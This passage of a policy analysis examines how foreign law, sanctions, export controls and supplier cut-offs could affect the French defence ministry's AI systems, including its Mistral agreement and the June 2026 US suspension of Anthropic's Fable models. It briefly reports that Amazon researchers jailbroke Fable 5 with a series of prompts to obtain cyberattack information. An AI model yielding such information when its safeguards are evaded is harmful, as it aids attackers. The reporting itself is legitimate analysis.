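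De Bilbao told the deputies that Microsoft cannot supply data when the keys are in the customer's vault under confidential computing. AWS said that Nitro, its hardware security system, prevents all its operators from accessing customers' data, and that the law cannot require a company to produce what it cannot access. If these descriptions are accurate, the claim that the provider can read the data is largely wrong. But the vendors are describing their own products, and the customer still has to trust the chip's designer, which is usually American. Researchers have also broken several generations of these protections, sometimes by tampering with the hardware, which a cloud company's staff can easily reach.

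Richard reports that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers encrypting, anonymising or splitting up data inadequate protection against foreign law, notably because the keys are usually in the cloud too. That reason is weaker for a customer that uses its own key vault and confidential computing. ANSSI's position is probably still the right default for military data, because the ministry would have to check that every part of such an arrangement works, and it could not undo a leak.

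### The American defence of the law

The US government says foreign critics exaggerate the danger. On 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats in a memo to challenge objections to the CLOUD Act and to raise the matter with foreign governments by 19 December. The State Department has not published the memo, but Reuters reviewed a copy, and EconoTimes quotes one line: "The U.S. CLOUD Act should not be conflated with China's data access rules".

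The comparison with China is fair but limited. China's intelligence law requires companies and citizens to assist the intelligence services, whereas an American prosecutor who wants the content of files has to persuade a judge that they contain evidence of a particular crime. The Justice Department says the CLOUD Act helps in cases of terrorism, violent crime, child exploitation and cybercrime. De Bilbao pointed out that the EU has a similar rule. Its 2023 e-evidence regulation lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever the data is stored.

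This defence of the CLOUD Act is persuasive for a town hall's data but mostly irrelevant to military data, because it doesn't address intelligence collection. A French defence official has little reason to fear a warrant in a child exploitation case, but good reason to fear surveillance under FISA, which doesn't require the target to be suspected of anything.

According to the Reuters report, Rubio also wrote that other countries were using concerns about American law to justify policies that could put American technology companies at a disadvantage. *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms’ Access* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that he cited France's certification scheme for cloud services and a draft EU law, which could bar American firms from some government contracts. He is right that these rules would favour European companies, but the legal risk can still be real, since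 a rule can protect both secrets and a domestic industry.

### SecNumCloud and the draft EU law

SecNumCloud, the French scheme, deals with foreign law mainly by certifying only operators that foreign courts have less power over. The 2022 rulebook requires the provider to have its headquarters in the EU. No non-European shareholder may hold more than 24 per cent of the capital or votes, and together such shareholders may hold no more than 39 per cent. The rulebook also restricts outside suppliers' access to customers' data. Google's representative said his company could not qualify "by construction", because its nationality and capital are American. ANSSI awards the certificate for three years and requires yearly audits.

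Since 2023, government policy has required state bodies to use certified services if they put particularly sensitive data on a commercial cloud, and a 2024 law confirmed the principle. Richard cites an estimate by France's national audit office that a certified service costs 25 to 40 per cent more than the same provider's ordinary one.

Google has entered this market another way, by supplying technology to S3NS, a company controlled by Thales, the French defence and electronics group whose largest shareholder is the French state. At the May 2026 hearing, Google's representative said that Thales alone runs S3NS and that Google has only an observer's seat, without a vote or a veto. S3NS's main service, Premi3ns, received its certificate in December 2025 after five years of work. The certificate covers computing infrastructure, platforms and containers (packages that hold a program and everything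 it needs to run), but not ready-made office software.

Under this arrangement, Google in California could not hand over a customer's file in response to an order if it has no copy and no way to fetch one. But Google still writes much of the software, so S3NS has to make sure that no update contains a hidden way to send data out. Microsoft described a similar arrangement with Bleu, a cloud company created by Orange and Capgemini. It said it owns no shares in Bleu and does not control its operation, and that Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud.

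France has so far failed to get the same protection into EU-wide rules. In 2023, it persuaded negotiators to add a level modelled on SecNumCloud to a draft European cloud certificate. Germany later moved away from the idea, after AWS announced a €7.8 billion investment in a "sovereign" cloud there. The level has been missing from the working documents since April 2024.

The European Commission tried again on 3 June 2026, when it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. The draft would set common criteria for sovereignty and give public buyers ways to reduce their dependence on non-European providers. According to EconoTimes, a progress report by the Council, where the member states negotiate, says the proposal should keep most of the market open to like-minded partners. The Council aims for adoption in the last quarter of 2027. Even if adopted, the law would probably matter more for ordinary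 government offices than for classified military systems, since EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

### Could an American order reach Mistral?

Mistral is a French company, but it does business in the United States. It has an office in California, and both Microsoft and AWS told the deputies that they offer its models on their clouds. Richard interprets the CLOUD Act to mean that having American customers can be enough to bring a foreign company under it. An American court would first have to establish that it has jurisdiction over Mistral, which depends on how closely the company's American activities relate to the case. Having an American shareholder would not be enough by itself to establish jurisdiction.

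A court could address its order to Mistral's American subsidiary or to the parent company in Paris. The subsidiary probably has no right to demand French defence files from its parent, so it wouldn't control them in the Act's sense. An order to the parent would cover more, and a judge could enforce it with fines against Mistral's American business. But French law makes it a crime to disclose defence secrets without authorisation. Mistral would almost certainly accept an American fine rather than face a French prosecution, because its headquarters, its founders and a military customer are in France.

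The order might also yield very little. The CLOUD Act applies to companies that provide communication services or remote computing. Mistral's online chat service plausibly fits that description, and Mistral has access to the questions users send it. If the ministry runs the software on its own machines, Mistral is not providing remote computing for that data. Prosecutors could still try an ordinary subpoena for Mistral's business records, but these would not include a document that never left the ministry.

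With an on-premises system, Mistral would probably hold:

- the original model's weights and its own source code, which contain nothing from the ministry;
- contracts, invoices and the names of the people it deals with;
- support messages, crash reports and usage statistics, if the ministry sends any;
- training documents or fine-tuned models, if its engineers worked on the company's own computers or took copies away.

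Crash reports deserve more care than they usually get, because they may well include the question the model was processing when it failed. The training material would be much more valuable to an outsider, and a fine-tuned model may reproduce parts of it. Neither party has said where Mistral will do the fine-tuning. If the work takes place on the ministry's machines and the results stay there, an American order to Mistral could reveal that the company works for the French armed forces, which it has already announced, but not much about what they asked its models.

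Asgard's maker, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, is clearly subject to American law, so an American court could order it to hand over its designs and maintenance records. The company would find it much harder to produce the ministry's files, because the machine is offline and only cleared French citizens maintain it. An American court order would not authorize the technicians at Mont-Valérien to remove a disk.

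## How a service could be cut off or changed from abroad

A provider can stop a service without reading the customer's data. Microsoft did this to an Israeli military unit in 2025. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services and had never accessed the content of the unit's files.

Encryption does not stop a foreign provider from cutting off a service. If the ministry kept its files on an American cloud and held the encryption keys itself, the company could still close the account, and the ministry could no longer retrieve its files. Spying can also happen without a cutoff, since a spy who is copying files has every reason to keep the service running. AI models add a further risk, because a provider can change how a model answers while leaving it running.

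### Ways to stop or change a model

The simplest way to cut off a service is to close the customer's account. Every request to a remote model carries a password or key, which the provider's server checks against a list. Once the provider deletes the entry, the next request fails. The customer also immediately loses access to anything stored only with that provider.

Software on the customer's own machine can include a licence check. Some programs contact the supplier every few weeks and stop if they get no reply. Others read a small file containing an expiry date and the supplier's digital signature, and start only if the signature is genuine and the date has not passed. This second check works on an air-gapped machine, so isolation alone does not guarantee that a program will keep running. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Hugh Milward of Microsoft told British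 MPs that Azure Local, a version of its cloud for customers' own premises, can run disconnected "over a period of time" for some kinds of work. A military buyer would want to know how long that period is.

The licence check is in the software that loads a model's weights, so a customer who has unencrypted weights can avoid it by using a different program. Several good ones are free. But if the supplier encrypts the weights so that only its own software can open them, an expired licence stops the model from running.

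Withholding updates stops nothing at first. The customer keeps a working system that slowly accumulates known security flaws and falls behind newer models.

A provider can also replace the model. Customers of a remote service usually request a model by name, and the provider chooses which weights run under that name. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check for systems that automatically adopt the latest model. If the ministry had tested a drafting assistant on 500 old arms contracts and found its error rate acceptable, those results would be weak evidence of how the assistant performed after the provider replaced the model.

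Filters, which are programs that screen questions and answers and block some of them, are even easier to change. Providers also train models to refuse certain requests. According to Greenberg Traurig, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic, are the same underlying model, but Mythos has some of these safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. If a provider changed its safeguards without notice, a naval engineer who asks a remote model to look for flaws in a ship's network software could be refused help that the model gave the day before.

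A provider can also change its terms on data. Anthropic required customers of Fable to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A customer that depends on a service may have to accept less secrecy to keep using it.

### Sanctions, export controls and terms of use

Sanctions forbid dealings with particular people, organisations or countries. Quell (2025) reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that, under the American order of February 2025 against Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), anyone who gives him "financial, material, or technological support" risks fines and prison. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* gives the maximum criminal penalty as twenty years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Because phrases like "material support"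 are vague, a cautious company may cut off more than the law requires.

According to Singh, in *U.S., Microsoft reach settlement over tech firm's sanctions violations*, Microsoft agreed to pay about $3 million over more than 1,300 apparent sanctions violations involving Cuba, Iran, Syria and Russia, which it had disclosed voluntarily. That sum is trivial for Microsoft, and the threat of prison probably has more influence on the people who decide whether to keep an account open.

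Export controls require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad or to a foreign person. The US Commerce Department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a general rule. It did this to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, citing a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

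Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as legally novel. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. But the letter treated remote use of a model as an export, and the licence requirement covered every foreign person worldwide. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

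A provider can enforce its own terms of use without a government order. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and it relied on them in the Israeli case. Companies can also fully or partly leave a market. Microsoft (2023) says it suspended all new sales in Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

### The prosecutor's email

In May 2025, staff at the International Criminal Court told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled the email address of Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor, and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. The United States had sanctioned him after the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister.

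Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in contact with the court since February, "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both accounts can be true, because one official can lose access while the court keeps its contract. Microsoft's wording did not make clear who had disconnected him.

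Milward told MPs on 10 February 2026 that the decision was the court's and "not Microsoft's". Microsoft then asked Parliament to correct his evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to The Register's *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. The correction makes the staff's account of Khan's email more credible, but it does not contradict Microsoft's claim that it kept serving the court.

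By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to withdraw its services, and in October it confirmed that it was moving from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, open-source software from a company owned by the German state. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading quoted in *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, says the sanctions have complicated the court's work but not halted it. He expects that sanctions on the whole institution would halt it.

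### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The Israeli case began on 6 August 2025, when the *Guardian* reported claims that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review nine days later.

According to Smith's letter, Microsoft had promised not to read the customer's files, so the reviewers used the company's own business records, including financial statements, emails and internal documents. They found evidence for parts of the report, such as the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions and left others running, including its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith said the company had discussed the decision with the ministry, but he did not give the ministry's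 response to the allegations.

For a military buyer, who was able to make this decision matters more than whether it was right, as many people will think it was. Microsoft, a private company, disabled services that a close American ally's armed forces were using, even though the data was stored in Europe. Smith mentioned no government order.

### Nineteen days without Fable

The American restrictions of June 2026 affected far more people. Just after Fable 5 came out, researchers at Amazon used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. Getting round safeguards this way is called jailbreaking. Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, according to press accounts collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

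The next day, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, according to an Anthropic source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models kept working.

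The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Other officials told Politico they had spent hours asking for cooperation and that export controls were a last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's conduct.

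On 26 June the department let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos again. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day, nineteen days after it had become unavailable. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

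Anthropic had also added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the talks as a way to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A French customer who logged back in on 1 July was therefore using a service that an American company had changed after negotiating with the American government. Nobody has published enough detail to show whether the customer would have noticed the change.

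French politicians responded within days. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. On 16 June, David Amiel, the civil service minister, extended several French-controlled AI tools to all state employees. According to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026), the state also barred them from using ChatGPT.

### What a copy of the weights changes

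If the ministry has a readable copy of a model on its own disk, neither the US government nor an American company can switch it off from abroad. A foreign government could still stop the supplier from providing newer versions or support. It could also declare the copy illegal under its own law, but it would need France's cooperation to enforce this against the ministry's machine.

The degree of control depends on the type of weights.

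| | Open weights on the ministry's machine | Licensed private weights on the ministry's machine | Remote service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop use | No outsider can do it remotely, though the licence may forbid some uses | The supplier, if its software checks a licence; otherwise it must enforce the contract in court | The provider, its host, or a government with power over either |
| Who can inspect the model | Anyone | The ministry, within the contract's limits, and the supplier | The provider; customers can only test the answers |
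| Who can alter the model | The ministry, as far as the licence allows | The ministry, if the licence allows it; the supplier only through updates the ministry installs | The provider, at any time |

With either kind of local copy, the ministry can compute a fingerprint of the weights file and check each morning that the model is the one it tested. It can also repeat an experiment under identical conditions or measure what happens inside the model as it answers. Even with open weights, however, it cannot find out what the model will do by reading the billions of numbers in the file, and the weights do not come with a list of the texts used in training.

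Open weights would also let the ministry find help without the original supplier in a dispute, because other organisations run the same model, fix the software around it and write about its faults. Private weights may be more capable or better suited to military work, but fewer outsiders know them. The licence terms of Mistral's agreement are secret, so the public cannot tell which column of the table applies to the ministry.

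### When the supplier stops cooperating

In a hypothetical case, an assistant on an air-gapped server at a naval base answers technicians' questions about faults in a frigate's sonar, using maintenance manuals stored on the same server. The supplier has delivered readable private weights and the software that runs them, but it suddenly stops all cooperation, perhaps because of a foreign order or a new owner.

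On the first day of a cut-off, the model gives technicians the same answers as the day before, because the weights, manuals and user accounts are all on the base. The administrators have lost the supplier's helpline and any work its engineers had not finished. They should immediately check the licence file for an expiry date. If there is one, the software will stop working on that date, and they have until then to get the weights running in other software.

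After six months, the assistant still works, but it is becoming outdated. It has no information about a sonar part that the navy introduced in the spring. Administrators can fix this fairly easily by adding the new manual to the server for the model to search. Security flaws are harder to deal with, and researchers will probably have published some in the software by then. The air gap keeps most attackers out, but files still arrive on physical media and insiders still have access. The authority that accredited the system must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The ministry can repair the flaws itself if it has the source code and engineers who understand it.

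After two years, the weights are as good as they were on day one, but newer models make fewer mistakes and can do jobs this one can't. Some hardware has failed, and replacement processors may need drivers that the old software doesn't support. Several of the administrators who set up the system have moved to other posts. The ministry would probably choose another model by this stage. It could keep its manuals, test questions and fine-tuning examples, but it would have to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests, because changes fitted to one model's weights don't generally work on another's.

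In the same dispute, technicians who relied on a remote service would lose access on the first day. A local copy gives the ministry time to find a replacement. How much time depends largely on what the ministry obtained beforehand: readable weights, source code, documentation, spare parts, and a licence that does not end with the contract.

### Would an ally do it?

Milward told the MPs that there was very little argument for cutting off an ally, since technology is one of America's greatest exports. He added that a company that willingly cut off its customers would soon go out of business, and that Microsoft would defend government customers in American courts. American policy partly supports his argument. A programme that President Trump created in July 2025 packages AI systems for allies and promises faster export licences, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's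 export controls* (2026).

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips is also reassuring for France, which is in neither of the two groups it restricts. The rule targets companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

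The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, answered Milward's point about allies by saying, "They were threatening to invade Greenland." Greenland belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. Byrne added that the White House's preferred weapon was tariffs for now but might one day be the suspension of cloud services. If so, the threat alone could extract a concession, and it would be most effective against an ally already in a crisis.

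I find the June order a better reply than Greenland, because it did not require any hostility towards allies.

Foreign customers lost the model because of a dispute between the American government and an American company. The government has not given up using export controls in this way. In October 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called them an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

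Military systems also last a long time, so small yearly risks add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a serious cut-off is 2 per cent each year, independently of other years. Over ten years the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18,$$

or nearly one in five. A deliberate, lasting cut-off of the French armed forces does seem improbable, but a sudden interruption of a few weeks has a recent precedent. An office that drafts routine letters could put up with that, while a crew planning a naval mission could not.

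A domestic supplier can also refuse a military's terms. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic declined a Pentagon contract that would have allowed use for "all lawful purposes", citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court, Nolan reports. The French ministry could have a similar disagreement with Mistral, and having the weights on its own machines would help in that case too.

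## Which dependencies remain

Mistral offered "full control over critical data and technologies" in January 2026 without defining the phrase. Its September funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, came closer to a definition by dividing control into four elements: data that stays inside the customer's boundaries, models the customer can adjust, private and predictable computing capacity, and running systems the customer can control and audit. A ministry could have all four on hardware with many American components. The definition does not address whether a customer could get another system beyond the one it already has.

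In a crisis lasting a few weeks, the ministry mainly needs its existing machines to keep working. Over the life of a weapon system it also needs new chips, security fixes and better models. The table separates these two needs for an air-gapped system with readable weights.

| Layer | Main supplier | What it could do to a delivered system | What it could refuse next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Probably Nvidia | Nothing remotely, but failed chips need replacing | New processors |
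| Servers | Hewlett Packard Enterprise, with Orange | Withhold spare parts and technicians | A larger or newer machine |
| System software | Nvidia for drivers, open-source projects for much of the rest | Stop it only through an expiring licence | Security fixes, support for new chips |
| Model | Mistral | Stop it only through a licence check in its own software | Newer weights |
| Engineers | AMIAD, Mistral and the server contractors | Stop maintaining it | People for new projects |
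| Capital | Mistral's shareholders | Nothing | Money for the next model |

### Chips and servers

The ministry has not named the maker of Asgard's accelerators, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and Army Recognition's description of the machine doesn't name it either. Nvidia is by far the most likely maker. Rondepierre told deputies that the ministry had to buy from the company. A 2026 parliamentary report on military dependencies also identifies Nvidia as the maker of the processors behind the forces' AI programmes, according to Theatrum Belli's *Les dépendances militaires de la France vis-à-vis de l’étranger (rapport parlementaire)*. AMD is the other plausible supplier, since Hewlett Packard Enterprise builds supercomputers with both companies' chips. Both companies are American, so the ministry depends on American export policy in either case.

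Choosing a European builder would not end the dependence on American chips. Bull, a French computer maker, won the contract for Alice Recoque, a civilian supercomputer meant to give Europe sovereign access to computing. Its design combines a processor from SiPearl, a European company, with accelerators from AMD, an American one, according to CEA, the French atomic energy commission. Bull also builds Nvidia machines. It opened a factory in Angers in October 2026 and plans to assemble Nvidia's Vera Rubin Ultra systems there from 2028, according to a post on Nvidia's blog, *From Earth to Orbit, France's Ecosystem Delivers Agentic Computing at Scale* (Ives, 2026). The ministry could therefore buy Asgard's successor from a French company, which would bring assembly and maintenance under French control but not the chips.

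Nvidia cannot send a command to an air-gapped machine. A chip could conceivably contain a hidden fault that a particular date triggers, and the ministry could hardly inspect billions of transistors for one. Ordinary wear is a more practical concern. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of the accelerators fail each year and nobody supplies spares. After four years the machine would still have

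$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

of its original capacity, so it would get slower but keep running.

A stockpile of spare processors would help replace broken chips but would not solve the problem of obsolescence. General Dominique Luzeaux, who ran the ministry's digital agency until 2023 and now works on digital transformation at NATO, raised the idea of strategic reserves of digital components at a hearing in March 2026. He pointed out that military equipment lasts for decades while electronics change within years, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 7* (2026).

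A chip embargo would harm training much more than inference. Each of Alice Recoque's accelerators has 432 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 24 billion weights takes up about 48, so one accelerator could hold nine copies, not counting the working memory each needs. A few servers could therefore answer questions for many users, but training a large model takes far more. The ministry could keep using its existing models for years under an embargo, but it would struggle to train new ones.

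### System software and networks

Accelerators need drivers, the programs that let other software use them, and Nvidia controls the ones for its chips. HPE sells a version of Nvidia's AI software for air-gapped sites, with security settings that follow American government standards, so the software can work without a connection to Nvidia (HPE, 2025). This is a general product, and the ministry has not said whether Asgard uses it. The ministry would still need to know what happens when the licence expires.

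Open-source software does not depend on a licence server, but somebody has to check each new version before it enters a classified network, and few users can check all the code they install. Luzeaux called open source both an answer and a vulnerability. As an example, he cited some very basic software that many developers download, written by a tiny group of Russian programmers at the Russian technology company Yandex.

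He also worried about routers, the devices that direct traffic through a network. The main suppliers are two American companies, Cisco and Juniper, and China's Huawei. Modern routers contain a lot of software and accept remote commands, which makes them a key dependency on ordinary networks. They are much less dangerous on an air-gapped network, because an attacker would first have to get inside it.

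### The model and the engineers

Mistral is French, but its models also have foreign suppliers. The company has not published where it trained its current models. When it released its first model in 2023, it thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. Mistral now sells its own computing capacity for training and inference, and says the money it raised in September will help expand it.

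Where a model was trained matters little once it is finished, because its weights are a file that Mistral can copy to France. But if a foreign host ended its contract halfway through the next model's training run, Mistral would have to find thousands of accelerators elsewhere, and the ministry would wait longer for that model.

It is harder to build a reserve of skilled staff than of processors. Luzeaux told the deputies that a data centre without documentation, or people able to supervise and operate it, is "an empty shell". His former agency had struggled to recruit enough specialists to oversee complex projects and their contractors. AMIAD's plan for 300 staff partly addresses this problem. Only some of Mistral's employees could help, because the company works in 20 countries and only cleared staff, in some cases only French citizens, can work on classified systems.

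### Who owns Mistral

In September 2025 ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-production machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. The investment made it the main shareholder, with about 11 per cent, according to Reuters' *Europe’s most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025). Invezz's *Mistral AI secures €1.7 billion as ASML becomes top backer* (2025) reports that ASML also gained a seat on Mistral's strategic committee.

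A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round. The co-leads were the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity, an American investor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Nvidia, the American fund Andreessen Horowitz, funds managed by BlackRock, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg also took part. Nvidia therefore owns part of Mistral and also makes chips that the ministry has trouble replacing.

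Mistral did not publish the size of each stake, but the valuation sets limits. It includes the new money, so if the round consisted only of new shares, the investors together received at most

$$\frac{3}{21} \approx 14\%$$

of the company. Samsung shared this with more than twenty others. ASML's 11 per cent would have shrunk to a little over 9 per cent if it had bought nothing, and it bought some. Neither company is close to a majority on these figures. Voting rights can differ from shareholdings, however, and Mistral has not disclosed those either.

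SecNumCloud's ownership limits provide a rough standard for judging Mistral's foreign ownership, although they apply to cloud operators and not to model developers. Samsung's new shares are well under the 24 per cent limit for a single non-European shareholder. It is less clear whether Mistral meets the 39 per cent limit for all non-European shareholders combined, since American funds led several of its early funding rounds.

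Shareholders cannot access a server at a naval base, but they can influence which customers and products the company favours, and they can sell their shares. French law requires government approval before a non-European investor takes control of a company in a sensitive field such as AI. Deputies who studied military dependencies are not entirely reassured by this rule. At an April 2026 hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), one of them cited the sale of the supplier LMB Aerospace as an example of competitor countries, particularly the United States, gaining control of strategic firms.

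### American software in the ministry

The French forces have relied on Microsoft since 2008, and 85 per cent of their IT purchases go to ten suppliers, all of them foreign, according to Theatrum Belli's summary of the deputies' report. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Chatelain, 2026), the digital inquiry's final report, describes the general dependence of the state as a whole on Microsoft's operating systems and office programs. It also describes a structural dependence on Oracle's databases and on VMware, whose software divides one physical server into several virtual ones.

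An old contract explains part of the dependence. Clubic's *Voici pourquoi l'armée française reste dépendante des technologies américaines* (2026) discusses the legacy of the ministry's "open bar" deal with Microsoft, so called because it gave the ministry broad use of the company's products for a flat fee. Under such a deal, installing Microsoft's software on one more computer costs almost nothing extra, while a competitor's product needs a new budget. After some years, staff have thousands of documents and in-house tools that work properly only with the original software. Luzeaux described the same problem in general terms, saying that recovering old maintenance and personnel data is expensive, especially when newer systems cannot read the format.

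The gendarmerie, a large military police force under the interior ministry, still has Microsoft Office on fewer than 2 per cent of its workstations, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. The armed forces probably have more specialised applications to convert, but the gendarmerie's example makes it hard to argue that they cannot move away from Microsoft.

This affects the Mistral agreement because people need ordinary computers to use a language model. The model could keep running on a French server while the laptops used to query it miss security updates. Chatelain's report lists interrupted updates among the vulnerabilities in a general cut-off. It is more positive about hosting, finding that ministries responsible for core state functions such as defence largely keep control of their systems.

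The ministry has also avoided Palantir, the American data-analysis company. Luzeaux said under oath that the ministry has no partnership with it. The ministry instead uses Artemis.IA, from a joint venture of the French companies Thales and Atos, and for the moment SitaWare, from the Danish company Systematic. But NATO's operational command signed a one-year contract for Palantir's Maven Smart System in March 2025, with options to extend it to 2030. French forces under NATO command would use that system. France could have blocked the trial, since NATO decides by consensus, but all 32 members approved it.

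### Two views of sovereignty

At the April hearing, Caroline Colombier, a deputy from the far-right Rassemblement national, took the strict view that a sovereign weapon needs sovereign parts, because a single component covered by ITAR, the American rules on arms exports, is enough to put French equipment under foreign legal constraint. She said French manufacturers request several hundred American licences every year.

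The argument is strongest where one missing part disables the whole system. Luzeaux, who does not share Colombier's conclusion, told the other inquiry that a break anywhere in the digital chain between sensors and weapons cancels a manoeuvre rather than just weakening it. In remarks published by the Assemblée nationale, that inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, later cited the American block on Anthropic's models as evidence that a kill switch was no longer just a hypothesis.

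Luzeaux argued that no country is sovereign over an entire value chain, so a state should choose its dependencies, rank them as critical, sensitive or negotiable, and respond in proportion. His goal is "reversibility", the ability to leave a supplier, rather than total sovereignty. François Cormier-Bouligeon and Aurélien Saintoul, who wrote the deputies' report, belong to opposing parties but agree that no army is self-sufficient, including America's. They want France to decide which capabilities must be fully sovereign, where it accepts a dependency, and on whom.

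ITAR supports the strict view more strongly for missiles than for computers. Its restrictions matter most when France wants to sell or transfer equipment, as in 2018, when an American part in the SCALP cruise missile held up a sale to Egypt. France isn't trying to export Asgard, and ordinary commercial AI chips generally come under a different set of American export controls. A foreign part inside a disconnected machine also gives its maker much less power than a foreign service gives its provider.

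The weakness of the second view is that officials can call a dependency reversible without preparing to reverse it. France's domestic intelligence service, which belongs to the interior ministry, chose Palantir in 2016, after the Paris attacks. It renewed the contract in 2019, 2022 and December 2025, although it had begun looking for a replacement early in the decade. In June 2026, the prime minister announced a switch to the French company ChapsVision. Chatelain raised these renewals with Luzeaux and told him that it was not always possible to turn back after an experiment.

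A ranking can also go out of date. Saintoul observed that France formed most of its dependencies with countries it considered reliable, and that they become less tolerable as tensions rise. Luzeaux estimates that rebuilding some independence in every critical digital field would take five to ten years, so France would have to start well before relations with a supplier worsened.

I think the second view is more useful, since the strict one would rule out every large AI machine that France can currently buy. But the ministry should call a dependency reversible only if there is a tested substitute, a budget for switching and a realistic estimate of how long that would take.

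### What the June 2026 decision changes

The ministry designated defence AI an essential security interest on 19 June 2026. It plans to control its dependencies without eliminating all of them. The practical changes are mostly in procurement.

A public buyer normally publishes a notice, waits for bids, compares them against announced criteria and lets losing bidders object. The Ministère des Armées says these procedures often fail to combine speed, access to advanced technology and trusted suppliers. The designation lets the ministry use exceptional purchasing methods that European law allows. Vautrin said this would cut delays from months to weeks where necessary and bring in new companies, including start-ups, sooner. AMIAD is responsible for carrying out the decision.

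Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU provides the relevant exception, which concerns security interests connected with arms. It could, for instance, let the ministry negotiate directly with one company without inviting others to bid, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets it narrowly and expects a state to justify its use. The designation strengthens the ministry's case but does not automatically exempt every AI purchase. Luzeaux had recommended something similar in March, with a written doctrine limiting the exception to cases of real need.

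The scope of the decision isn't entirely clear. The release's definition, limited to systems for using or suppressing force, would exclude an assistant for the personnel office, but Vautrin also mentioned cybersecurity, intelligence and the preparation of forces. The ministry will probably have to determine what the decision covers one purchase at a time.

Mistral may gain less from this than its competitors. It already has a framework agreement, while a start-up without one could now get a contract much faster.

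### The price of a national choice

Choosing Mistral means accepting a weaker model for some work. Szczepanski's analysis describes the company as weaker than the industry's leaders, and the title of Mistral's September announcement presents the technological frontier as a goal. The announcement contains no test scores comparing the company's models with closed or open-weight competitors. General rankings would show only part of how well the models suit military work, because they rarely test models on French military abbreviations or procurement rules.

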